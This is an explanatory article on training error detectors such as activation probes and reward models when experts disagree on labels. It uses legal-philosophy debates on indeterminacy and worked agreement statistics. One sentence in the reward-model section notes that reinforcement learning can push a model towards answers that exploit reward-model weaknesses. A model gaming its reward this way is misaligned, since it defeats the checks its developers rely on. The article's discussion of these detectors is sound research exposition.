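# Training error detectors where experts disagree about what counts as an error

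## Error detectors and the labels they learn from

An error detector is a trained system that scores statements or answers, usually written by a language model, for error. Developers build them because language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones and produce far more text than people can check. Some detectors are probes, which are small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activations. Others are reward models, which give a whole answer a score, or language models instructed to act as judges.

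Probes and reward models learn from statements that a person or procedure has labelled right or wrong. Labelling a statement about the date of a court judgment is tedious but rarely controversial. In law, medicine and other contested fields, qualified people often give the same statement opposite labels, and lawyers and philosophers dispute whether one of them must be mistaken. A detector trained on such labels still returns a score for every statement, but it is hard to know what the score measures.

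### Probes

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The list has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and 8,192 in the much larger LLaMA 70B. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes meant for everyday use with Google's main models.

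To make a probe, a developer runs the language model over statements that already carry labels, records the activations and fits a formula to them. The language model itself usually stays as it was. In logistic regression the formula is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ a list of weights (one per activation), $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ comes out high for statements labelled "error" and low for the rest.

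The difference of class means is simpler. The developer averages the activations of all statements labelled "error", averages those of all the others, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is $w$, and a new statement scores high if its activations point the same way. This method uses only the two averages, while logistic regression uses every training example. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, logistic regression can therefore find a better dividing direction when the averages give a poor one. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two methods on medical questions in four language models and found nearly equal results in most styles of writing, except note-style text, where the difference of means did better.

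Probes are attractive because they use activations the language model has already computed, so running them takes almost no extra compute. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing its answer. A system with such a probe can stop and decline to answer when the probe's scores rise.

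### Reward models

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually make one by replacing the output layer of a trained language model with a component that produces a score. Its training labels can be ratings but are more often choices between two answers, because people find comparing easier than grading. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public data set. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one language model answered "Jacob Zuma" and another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change. The person comparing them preferred the second answer. Training then pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one.

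Such a label records only which answer won, so only differences between scores carry information. Adding ten points to every score would not change any comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward score as the probability that an answer is correct. The label also doesn't record why the answer won. The person in the South African example may have cared about the right name or liked the cautious tone. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, list helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity among the things people weigh at once when making a single choice.

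Developers use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to train other language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its answers get higher scores. Weaknesses in the reward model matter more in the second use, because training can push the language model towards answers that exploit them. To limit this, developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

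Probes and reward models are similar despite their different uses. Liu and colleagues show that when a reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. In both probes and reward models, the labels determine the learned weights.

### What a label contributes

A detector's target is what its developer intends it to predict, such as the true answer, the majority view, or the ruling of a named court. The gold label is the single label that the developer treats as correct for an item. The gold label can differ from the target even when all the experts agree.

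Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labels from Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with access to web search, which marked each name or date as "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as invented, so a real but obscure person whom the search failed to find was labelled a fabrication in the training data. In a check on 50 items, a human labeller agreed with the model 84% of the time. On passages with planted mistakes, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. The probes therefore learned to predict labels that are close to the truth about names and dates but sometimes wrong.

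*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler rule, counting an answer as correct if its text roughly matched a reference answer. On one of the test sets, which asks about obscure people and things, a language model responded in up to 21.7% of cases by asking which person the question was about. The matching rule marked all of these requests as errors, so a probe that sensibly did not flag them would have scored lower.

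A language model's activations may well carry information about whether a statement is true, along with information about its length, tone and topic. The labels determine which of these the probe uses. Machine-learning researchers call the labels "ground truth", a phrase that hides this dependence. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, illustrate it with a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. Its makers counted a crater as fresh only if they had pictures of the spot from before and after the impact. They labelled a new crater "not fresh" if they had no earlier picture, however new it looked.

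### Five lawyers and one clause

Suppose an AI system states that a clause in an insurance contract bars a policyholder's claim. Five lawyers review the statement against the contract and the facts. Three label it an error and two label it correct. If the labels are combined by majority vote, as is common, the gold label becomes "error" and the two dissenting votes are dropped from the data.

In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) gave American judges two insurance disputes of a kind on which courts had reached opposite results. In one, workers had fallen ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the policy excluded injuries caused by pollution. Of 33 judges, 4 thought that pollution had caused the injury, 20 thought it had not, and 9 could not decide. In the other, blasting had damaged a house, and the policy excluded "earth movement".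 The judges split 7 to 22, with 2 undecided. They were also poor at estimating how many other judges shared their view. The four who thought pollution had caused the injury expected, on average, that about 70% of judges would agree with them, but only 12% did. A labeller's belief that any competent lawyer would agree is therefore weak evidence that other lawyers would.

Suppose the five lawyers label several thousand statements and a developer trains a detector on their majority votes. The detector could learn at least three different things.

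An error detector could learn the right answer. If the law gives a clause one correct reading, the AI's statement about it is either an error or not, regardless of how the experts voted.

The detector could learn what most qualified lawyers would say, but five lawyers are a small sample. If 60% of all lawyers thought the statement correct, most members of a randomly chosen panel of five would still call it an error about 32% of the time.

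The detector could instead learn the habits of these particular lawyers. Perhaps three of them act mostly for policyholders and read every exclusion narrowly. Annotator idiosyncrasy, a pattern that comes from who gave the labels and that other competent experts do not share, can be hard to spot from the data set alone. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) reports on a panel that judged whether pairs of sentences had the same legal meaning, and two of its members regularly disagreed with the other three. A majority vote would mostly reproduce the reading of the three, and the votes do not show which group is closer to the rest of the profession.

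A single person can have as much influence on the labels. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), two legally trained annotators decided whether passages from French court decisions apply a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. One said yes to 67% of the 1,015 items and the other to 50%. A third annotator settled the 339 items on which they differed and answered no to 92.6% of them, so one person's strictness about borderline passages determined a third of the gold labels.

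The usual test of a detector does not show which of these things it has learned. Developers train the detector on one part of the labelled data and measure its accuracy on the rest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* points out that the data used to train a system also becomes the standard for judging it. The test exposes a detector that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned the labellers' habits, because those habits affect both parts of the data.

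Some invented numbers make the problem concrete. Assume that every statement has a right answer and that the five lawyers have labelled 100 test statements:

- On 90 statements, the right answer, the view of most lawyers and the panel's label coincide.
- On 6, the panel departs from most lawyers, and most lawyers are right.
- On 4, the panel and most lawyers agree, and both are wrong.

A detector that copies the panel scores 100%, one that predicts the view of most lawyers scores 94%, and one that always gets the law right scores 90%. The score alone doesn't show which of these targets a detector has learned, since one that scores 90% might always be right about the law or might copy the panel with some mistakes. Only statements on which the candidate targets give opposite labels can distinguish them, and the labels for those statements have to come from outside the panel.

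### Measuring agreement and ranking

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters one can average over pairs. The five lawyers form ten pairs, and on the disputed clause only four of these agree:

Agreeing pairs: 3 (among the three who said "error") + 1 (the two who said "correct") = 4  
Percentage agreement: 4 / 10 = 40%

The weakness of this measure is that raters agree fairly often by luck. Chance-corrected agreement subtracts the amount that their overall rates of each label would produce anyway. For two raters the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. In the French data, both annotators said yes to 425 items and both said no to 251, which makes 66.6% agreement. Since their rates of yes were 50% and 67%:

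Expected by chance: (0.50 × 0.67) + (0.50 × 0.33) = 0.50  
Kappa: (0.666 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.33

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. On the conventional scale that *LAMUS* (2026) reproduces, 0.33 counts as "fair" and anything above 0.80 as "almost perfect". Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters. The *JUDGEBERT* panel had an alpha of only 0.10 on legal meaning.

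Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item gets the same label. If two lawyers each flag 5 statements out of 100 and never the same ones, they agree on 90% of the items, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a milder case, in which two annotators gave most summaries of court judgments the same high ratings, and concludes that kappa was uninformative on its own there. A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, because lawyers with the same training can agree almost perfectly and still make the same mistake.

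AUROC measures the detector instead of the raters. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive item (here, a statement labelled "error") a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Say that two statements labelled "error" score 0.9 and 0.6, and two labelled "correct" score 0.7 and 0.2:

Pairs in the right order: 0.9 > 0.7, 0.9 > 0.2 and 0.6 > 0.2, but not 0.6 > 0.7  
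AUROC: 3 / 4 = 0.75

AUROC depends only on how well the order of the scores matches the gold labels. Suppose the statement that scored 0.6 is the one about the insurance clause, which was labeled by a 3–2 vote. If one lawyer in the majority changes sides, the statement moves to the "correct" group. All three pairs are then in the right order, and the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1 even though the detector hasn't changed.

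### Contested items and hard items

A contested item is a statement or answer on which qualified, informed experts give different labels. The definition requires informed experts because experts also disagree on questions that are merely hard. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, included 30 factual queries that call for no interpretation, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a named case. Five lawyers answering from memory could easily split 3 to 2 on such a query, but those who were wrong would change their answer after checking the law report.

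Even checkable errors can be subtle. When asked about a Judge Wilgarten, who never existed, one system cited a real case that a different judge had decided. A hurried reader might miss the error, but lawyers who looked up the case would agree that it was one.

The same study also included questions about circuit splits, in which federal appeals courts for different regions of the United States answer the same legal question differently. Lawyers across the country may disagree about whether a statute requires employers to accommodate a disabled worker's commute, but what one region's appeals court has held on the point is much closer to something a lawyer can look up. Specifying whose ruling counts can therefore make a contested item checkable, though it also changes the question being judged.

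The French citation data falls somewhere in between. Whether a court applied a particular article seems to be a matter of fact about the court's reasoning, but the annotators had only the passage to judge from. In 43.4% of the disputes, the third annotator classed the passage as describing facts or a party's claims without any judicial reasoning. Floro and colleagues compare the pattern to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that legal concepts have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" where their application is uncertain.

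Experts can split 3–2 on either a contested item or a hard one, so a vote count alone can't distinguish them. An item is hard if the disagreeing experts would accept some further step as settling the matter, such as opening the law report, running the search again or waiting for the biopsy. It is contested if no such step exists. Spending money on a further step therefore improves the label only for hard items. The insurance clause is contested, since the five lawyers still disagree after reading the contract, the facts and the earlier cases.

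## Deciding whether a disputed question has a right answer

Even on a contested item such as the insurance clause, one side may be right. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether such questions have right answers, and a developer who turns a split vote into a single gold label in effect assumes that they do.

Legal indeterminacy is the thesis that legal reasons sometimes fail to justify exactly one outcome. When a question is indeterminate in this sense, a detector has no single right answer to learn, and a gold label of "error" penalises an AI system for choosing a permissible reading. If the question does have a single right answer, either the two dissenting lawyers or the three in the majority are mistaken.

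### A chicken coop on iron wheels

English law once made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it along a road behind his tractor. Magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not consider a chicken coop a vehicle. In *Garner v Burr*, reported in 1951, the appeal court held that they should have convicted him. The Lord Chief Justice accepted that a dictionary would define a vehicle mainly as a means of carrying people or goods, and that the magistrates had not found that the coop contained anything. But iron tyres damage roads, and he read the Act as "clearly aimed at anything which will run on wheels" behind a tractor or other motor vehicle.

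In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott traces the dispute to two principles that both courts presumably accepted. Courts should read a statute as creating criminal liability only if it does so unequivocally, and they should give effect to Parliament's purpose in passing it. Endicott has to guess at the magistrates' reasons, but the first principle would explain why they acquitted Burr, and the second explains the conviction. Everyone involved knew the English word "vehicle" and knew what Burr had done.

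Suppose an AI system had written "Burr committed an offence" after the acquittal and before the appeal. Whether that sentence was an error depends on which theory of law is correct.

### Justifying an outcome and causing one

Leiter's *Legal Indeterminacy* (1995) precisely states the thesis that law is indeterminate, as a claim about the class of legitimate legal reasons. This class has four parts: the sources of law, such as statutes and earlier decisions; the accepted ways of deriving rules from them; the accepted ways of sorting facts into legally significant categories; and the reasoning that takes a judge from rules and facts to a decision. In Burr's case, the Act is a source, and the two principles are ways of deriving a rule from it. Describing the coop as "a shed" or "a thing on wheels" sorts the facts.

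The law is rationally indeterminate on a question if legal reasons justify more than one outcome. Leiter distinguishes two degrees. The law is indeterminate in the strict sense if the reasons could justify any outcome, and merely underdeterminate if they justify several outcomes but rule out others. He thinks other writers have made too much of the difference, since in both cases the judge's final choice is legally unconstrained. The opposing view is formalism, which Leiter (2010) describes in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism* as the claim that legal reasons justify exactly one outcome.

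Causal indeterminacy is a separate matter. The law is causally indeterminate if legal reasons are not enough to bring about the decision, so explaining it requires something else, such as the judge's politics or sense of fairness. Suppose the law allowed either verdict on Burr, but every magistrate in the district kept chickens and so would have acquitted him. The outcome would be easy to predict although the law did not require it. If instead the law required a conviction and a magistrate acquitted Burr out of friendship, the law would be rationally determinate, but legal reasons would not have produced the verdict.

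Leiter complains that several critics of indeterminacy confuse the two ideas. It is easy to make the same mistake with labels. If a lawyer's choice of clients predicts how that lawyer labels insurance clauses, something other than the law has influenced the labels. It doesn't follow that the law supports both readings of a disputed clause.

### Hart's core and penumbra

The distinction between core and penumbra, to which Floro and colleagues compared their French data, comes from H. L. A. Hart, who took a middle position that most later writers start from. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words need a core of clear cases, or nobody could use them to communicate a rule. Cases in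 the penumbra resemble the standard case in some respects and differ in others, so someone has to decide whether the word applies, and neither logic nor the facts settle that decision.

Such a decision need not be arbitrary. Hart thought a judge could have sound reasons for it, based on a view of what the law ought to be, even though those reasons are not logically conclusive. In an unpublished 1956 essay, which Shaw analyses in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart places judicial discretion between arbitrary choice and the mechanical application of a rule.

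An iron-wheeled coop seems a good example of the penumbra. It rolls and a tractor can tow it, but it carries nobody and mostly stands in a field. On Hart's view, then, the existing law required neither verdict, and the appeal court made new law when it chose one, for the good reason that iron wheels damage roads. The AI system's sentence would have been premature, because it reported as settled a question that no court with the power to settle it had yet decided.

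Lon Fuller attacked Hart's idea of the core. He imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful whether the rule against vehicles in the park forbids the memorial. According to Schauer in the *New York University Law Review*, Fuller read Hart as saying that the ordinary meaning of single words determines the core.

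The example refutes that version of the theory, but not a better one. Endicott points out that speakers share an ability to use "vehicle" in ways that depend on the context, so the same object might count as a vehicle for a rule about tyres but not for a tax. On this view, a case belongs to the core when everything relevant, including the purpose of the rule, supports the same answer, so a labeller can't use a dictionary to find the core.

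Hart's theory also depends less on language than it may seem to. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, argues that Hart was mainly recommending a policy of applying rules in a way that leaves some cases for judges to decide later, because rules work better that way. If Bix is right, a legal system could choose to have less discretion, for example by ruling that doubtful cases never count as offences.

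### The realists and critical legal studies

The American legal realists, most active in the 1920s and 1930s, were lawyers who compared what courts did with the reasons they gave. One of them, Karl Llewellyn, argued that the accepted maxims for reading statutes come in opposing pairs, so a competent lawyer can usually find one for either side. He also argued that a later court can read an earlier decision broadly or narrowly. *Garner v Burr* fits the pattern of opposing maxims. "Read criminal statutes narrowly" supports an acquittal, while "read statutes in the light of their purpose" supports a conviction, and no further maxim ranks the two.

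The realists argued that if legal reasons do not single out a decision, a theory that tells judges which decision those reasons require will fail, and scholars would do better to study what produces decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* compares this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's proposal to replace the theory of knowledge with psychology. Most realists thought that judges responded to non-legal reasons, such as fairness or the customs of a trade. In Burr's case, they would have asked how the judges felt about damaged roads and about farmers.

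In that account, the claim applies to most of the cases that people litigate, not to all of the law. This restriction matters because people seldom pay for a lawsuit whose result is obvious. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, Hart's main criticism of the realists was that they exaggerated how much of the law is unclear. The chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* in *The Concept of Law* begins with the observation that law could not exist unless large numbers of people could see what a general rule required of them without further instruction. This criticism has little force against the restricted claim, since Hart also thought that hard cases leave judges a choice.

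Leslie Green raised a more awkward objection, which Leiter's blog discusses (Leiter Reports, 2009). If the realists' arguments work, they should show that the legal system contains no binding rules anywhere. Green suggested reading the realists as holding that legal rules are only permissive, meaning that they give judges reasons that other reasons can defeat, often on appeal and less often in routine cases. Leiter still called the objection an important challenge in *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis* (Leiter Reports, 2024). By contrast, Dagan's *The Real Legacy of American Legal Realism* (2024) argues that Leiter presents the realists as too moderate and understates their attack on statutes and precedents as a guide to decisions.

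One can also accept the realists' evidence and reject the usual conclusion. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, distinguishes metaphysical indeterminacy, where no right answer exists, from epistemic indeterminacy, where nobody can establish what it is. He concludes that realist arguments do not undermine the belief that right answers exist and only modestly weaken the belief that lawyers can find them. Leiter Reports (2022) agrees that the arguments are epistemic but holds that they can sometimes support the metaphysical conclusion as well. Leiter has a point if law is something people make, since it would be odd for a human practice to contain answers that none of its practitioners could ever establish. But turning that oddity into an argument requires a theory of what law is. Pairs of opposing maxims are not enough, because one maxim in each pair might deserve more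 weight in the case at hand.

Some members of critical legal studies, a movement of American legal scholars that began in the 1970s, went further and denied that there are any easy cases. Mark Tushnet argued that a case looks easy only against background assumptions, and that those assumptions can change. A lorry without tyres is plainly a vehicle today, but a court in an imagined society might hold otherwise. Leiter replies that nobody claimed easy cases would stay easy for ever. A litigant worried about an unconstrained judge cares whether a case is easy now, and so does a developer labelling an AI system's statement about current law.

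Leiter is equally unimpressed by some defences of easy cases. A favourite example in that literature is that a writer did not violate antitrust law by writing the first paragraph of an article. He notes that choosing such examples can make the law look as determinate as one likes, just as choosing only cases that reached an appeal court can make it look chaotic. A developer can't use either sample to estimate how many of the questions users ask an AI system have a settled answer.

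### Dworkin's Sunday contract

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, argued that hard legal cases almost always have right answers. *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin, 1978) attacks the opposing view, using the example of a hypothetical statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The public is divided over whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious. Few of the legislators thought about the question when they voted, and they are now evenly split on it.

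Dworkin starts from how lawyers talk. They treat every exchange of promises as either a valid contract or not, and judges have a duty to enforce it if it is valid and a duty not to if it isn't. Similarly, people may never find out whether Richard III murdered the princes, but they don't conclude that he neither did nor didn't. An opponent who thinks Tom's contract is different has to explain why, and Dworkin considers two possible explanations.

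Dworkin argues that existing legal systems have no third category between valid and invalid, though he agrees that a system could have one. It could enforce contracts between people over 21, refuse to enforce those involving anyone under 16, and call those in between "inchoate", leaving them to the judge's discretion. Lawyers in existing systems have no such word, and they use "not valid" as the plain denial of "valid". Saying that the law may be silent doesn't help the opponent, since that treats "the law" as a person who can decline to speak. Dworkin admits that these arguments are not conclusive, but they put the burden of proof on the opponent. The same reasoning applies to Burr, because English law has no intermediate status between having committed an offence and not having committed one.

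Alternatively, the opponent might accept that there are only two categories but say that some cases don't definitely belong to either, just as some people are neither definitely middle-aged nor definitely not. Most arguments for indeterminacy take this form, and Dworkin answers several of them separately.

#### The argument from vagueness

Dworkin rejects the argument that a statute leaves some contracts undecided if it uses a vague word such as "sacrilegious." He replies that the words of a statute do not determine its legal effect by themselves, because lawyers also have principles for interpreting vague words, and a principle can settle what the words leave open. Suppose the principle is that a vague statute changes the law only as far as the indisputable core of its language requires. Tom's contract is then valid because it is not indisputably sacrilegious, so the legal question has an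 answer even though the word is still vague.

The magistrates in Burr's case may have relied on the principle that a criminal statute covers only what it covers unequivocally. Under that principle, doubt about whether a coop is a vehicle is itself a reason to acquit.

An obvious objection is that "indisputable" is vague too, since in some cases it is unclear whether there is any doubt. Dworkin answers using his opponent's own assumption that "this contract is sacrilegious" is true, false or neither. If it is true, then "it is true that this contract is sacrilegious" is also true. If it is false or neither, the longer sentence is false. The longer sentence is therefore always either true or false, so the interpretive principle can rely on it.

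This argument works against someone who holds exactly that three-way view, but it will not help a judge who cannot tell whether the contract is sacrilegious or borderline. Dworkin concedes this in a footnote and says that the difficulty is his opponent's. The more serious difficulty in *Garner v Burr* is that two principles of interpretation conflict. Dworkin has shown that vague words need not make the law indeterminate, but he still needs a reason to think that one of the principles takes precedence.

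#### The argument from controversy

Dworkin thinks that people who appeal to vagueness are usually moved by the simpler fact that reasonable lawyers disagree about Tom's contract and neither side can prove the other wrong. Their unstated premise, which he calls the demonstrability thesis, is that a statement cannot be true unless someone who knew all the "hard facts" (physical facts and facts about what people do and think) could prove it to any rational person. A developer may be tempted to reason the same way, from "our experts can't agree" to "there is no answer".

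He argues against it by describing a group of scholars who discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, and deny only what contradicts it, so many questions about David have no answer. Under looser rules, they may also assert whatever best explains what Dickens wrote. They can then argue about whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth. Nobody can prove it either way, but some hypotheses explain David's later behaviour better than others. A sceptic who tells the scholars that no answer is better than any other will probably find one more convincing after listening for a while.

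Dworkin argues that a sceptic could not discredit the scholars' opinions just by showing what causes them. He imagines a machine that predicts each scholar's view of David from the scholar's blood chemistry. Even then, the scholars would have the reasons they learned to recognise in their discipline, and the machine would not show that one side's reasons were no better than the other's. A detector that predicts individual lawyers' votes from their careers would be a little like that machine. It could reveal annotator idiosyncrasy, but it could not establish that the question dividing the lawyers has no right answer.

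Dworkin holds that law resembles the looser game. A legal statement is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it better than it supports the opposite. One justification is better than another if it fits the settled law better or, where they fit equally well, if it is superior as political morality. In a mature legal system with many statutes and decisions, he expects ties to be "so rare as to be exotic", but they remain possible. Similarly, a player of the looser game should say that there is no right answer to whether David had type-A blood, because nothing in Dickens bears on it.

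On this view, the AI system's sentence was already true or false before the appeal, and one of the two courts in *Garner v Burr* was wrong. It might have been the higher one. To find out, one would have to ask which verdict belongs to the best account of English criminal law as a whole. That account would have to explain how much warning people deserve before the state punishes them, and how far courts should help Parliament achieve its aims.

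The theory depends on two claims that many lawyers reject. The first is that legal practice is like the looser game, which, as Dworkin says, is a question of fact about each legal system. The second is that some moral views are better than others, since otherwise political morality could not break ties. A moral sceptic will say that political morality adds nothing. Dworkin replies that sceptics have not made their case, but admits he has not shown that nobody could.

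Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis*, defends the moral claim by arguing that if there were no moral truth, people would be making their values up. He also reports a radio discussion in which Lord Bingham, then Britain's most senior judge, called it "bizarre" to think that disputes in the highest appeal courts have right answers. Guest searched Bingham's judgments and found him describing legal conclusions as "correct" and even "plainly correct". This wording is weaker evidence for right answers than Guest suggests, because a judge has to decide for one side and give reasons, and would probably write the same way even if the law had left the question open.

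#### Disagreement about what makes law

In his later book *Law's Empire* (1986), which Endicott discusses at length, Dworkin used disagreement among lawyers as an argument against his opponents. Besides disagreeing about facts and borderline words, lawyers disagree about what makes a legal statement true, such as how much a statute's purpose should count against its wording. Dworkin called these disputes theoretical disagreements. He argued that if law consisted only of what lawyers' shared tests identify, there would be no law to disagree about where those tests gave no answer, and everyone arguing about Burr's case would be confused or dishonest.

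Endicott replies that people can share a language and still disagree about what someone did by using it. Both courts knew the same word but disagreed about what Parliament had prohibited by using it in a statute about tyres. We can therefore explain how the judges sincerely disagreed, rather than talked past each other, without the theory that law is the best moral justification of past decisions. This doesn't show that one side had the better answer, and Endicott thinks that sometimes neither side does.

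### Bald tyres and hidden boundaries

Dworkin's opponents can restate the argument from vagueness more carefully. Endicott uses the example of a rule against careless driving that counts driving on bald tyres as careless. A new tyre is not bald. If a tyre is not bald, losing one molecule of rubber won't make it bald. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that no tyre is ever bald, so nobody can break the rule by driving on bald tyres. This is a sorites paradox, in which each premise looks true but the conclusion is absurd.

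Dworkin might answer that lawmakers seldom use words like "bald" and prefer abstract standards such as "careless" or "reasonable". On this view, a judge must work out a theory of how much care drivers owe one another, and the theory determines where the line falls. Endicott accepts this description but denies that it solves the problem, because the considerations that bear on carelessness are more complicated than those that bear on baldness but no more precise. Even the best theory of careless driving won't distinguish one tyre in the series from the next, and a theory on which a single molecule made the difference would be a bad one.

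Endicott is cautious about *Garner v Burr*. He says the application of "vehicle" was indeterminate if the principles the courts had to follow required neither a conviction nor an acquittal. In that case, either verdict was compatible with the law as it stood, and the appeal court's decision moved the law in one direction. But neither the courts' disagreement nor the Lord Chief Justice's confidence proves whether the case was indeterminate. Endicott explains what indeterminacy would consist in, but he doesn't offer a test for detecting it.

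Epistemicism, the most radical response to the paradox, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On this view, losing one particular molecule makes a tyre bald, so the premise about losing one molecule is false at exactly one point in the series. The boundary depends on how people use the word, and nobody could keep track of it because slight changes in usage would move it. Most people find this hard to believe, but epistemicism explains the paradox without giving up any valid rule of inference or the ordinary logical principle that every statement is true or false.

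If epistemicism is true, it seems to follow that the law has a right answer in every borderline case, and Endicott accepts that implication in *Vagueness in Law* (2000). Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues that it does not follow, because the boundary of a word need not determine the content of the law. For example, "vehicle" might have a sharp hidden boundary while a legal principle allows judges in borderline cases to treat the object before them as falling on either side of it. There would then be a fact about whether a coop is a vehicle in the language of the Act, but no single right answer about what the court should do with Burr.

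Conversely, the everyday word "vehicle" could be vague while every case still had an answer in law. This would happen if legal contexts fixed a precise standard for the word and judges had to apply the standard in force when Parliament used it.

The philosopher Scott Soames points out that lawmakers often use vague words on purpose, so that judges can later settle doubtful cases in the way that best serves the law's aim. Whether a ban on vehicles in the park should cover skateboards, for example, might depend on whether it was meant to reduce pollution or overcrowding. Soames thinks epistemicists cannot allow this, because they hold that the word "vehicle" already includes or excludes skateboards. Silk replies that the lawmakers' aim may be one of the facts about usage that help fix the word's boundary, in which case evidence about the aim is also evidence about the boundary.

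Silk constructs these combinations to show that they are consistent, and does not claim that any real legal system works like either. A theory of vagueness might still make one theory of law more plausible than another. But his argument shows that developers can decide how to label a disputed statement without first solving the sorites paradox, as long as they know what judges may and must do with doubtful cases, which is a question about law.

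### Four ways to label Burr's case

The policies below are extrapolations from these philosophers' theories. None of the philosophers proposed a way to label training data, and some might well reject these policies.

If Dworkin is right, "Burr committed an offence" has a single correct label, and experts' judgements are fallible evidence of what it is. A developer may then use one gold label per item, but should treat it as an estimate. Arguments count for more than votes, because a lone dissenter with the best account of the law is right. The developer should therefore collect experts' reasons along with their votes, and revise a label if a better argument turns up.

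Epistemicism leads to the same policy only if the law follows the word's hidden boundary, and Silk shows that it doesn't have to. Epistemicism also makes the policy much less useful. Lawyers can get closer to Dworkin's right answer through argument, but nobody can know where an epistemicist's boundary lies, so hiring fifty experts instead of five would not bring the label for a true borderline case any closer to the truth.

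One policy is to add a third gold label, **"no determinate answer"**, for questions the law had not settled. The AI system's sentence presents an open question as settled, so both "correct" and "error" would misdescribe it. Hart's penumbra supports this policy, and so does Endicott's account of Burr's case if neither principle prevailed.

Labellers may use the third label, "no determinate answer", to mean "I don't know". Dworkin distinguishes being uncertain which side has the better case from believing that neither has. The second is a substantive legal opinion and needs its own argument, so labellers need a separate box for each. A developer also cannot create the third label afterwards from a split vote, because when three lawyers say "error" and two say "correct", all five have said that the question has an answer.

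**A set of acceptable labels.** Law is underdeterminate, in Leiter's sense, when it justifies several outcomes but not just any outcome. This suggests accepting every answer that the legal reasons support. The policy suits text that makes or recommends a decision better than text that reports existing law. Before the appeal, draft judgments convicting and acquitting Burr could both have been legally sound, but a flat statement that he had committed an offence would still have been too strong.

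Under this policy, if both verdicts on a yes-or-no question are acceptable, a detector that checks only verdicts has nothing to flag. The difference between "more than one outcome" and "any outcome" matters here, although Leiter thought it unimportant for the legitimacy of judging. Labelling each verdict together with its ground restores that difference. A conviction because the Act protects roads and an acquittal because criminal statutes need clear words are both acceptable, but an acquittal because iron wheels do not damage roads is an error.

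The realists' programme suggests dropping the question of correctness and training the detector to predict court rulings. This is attractive because the label eventually becomes available, at least in cases that a court decides. If nobody had appealed Burr's acquittal, the appeal court's view would have stayed unknown. This kind of gap in the observations is called label indeterminacy, and it can exist even where the law is clear.

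A forecast needs a named court, since the magistrates and the appeal court gave opposite verdicts on Burr. It also needs information beyond the law. If non-legal reasons influence decisions, a good forecaster will learn them, and it may flag a sound legal argument as an error because a particular judge dislikes farmers. According to the encyclopedia's account of naturalism, the leading social-science models of judicial decisions do better than coin tosses, "but not much". More accurate forecasts would make the policy more useful to a client deciding whether to sue, but they would not help a judge decide how to rule, because a prediction of the judge's own ruling is not a reason for it.

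The appeal changes most of these labels. A date is therefore part of what a gold label means:

| Policy | Before the appeal | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden label | "Correct" or "error", whichever the better legal argument supports | The same test, with the ruling now part of the settled law |
| Third label | "No determinate answer" | "Correct" |
| Set of acceptable labels | Conviction or acquittal, each on a sound ground | Conviction only |
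| Prediction | The probability that the named court convicts | A high probability of conviction in similar cases |

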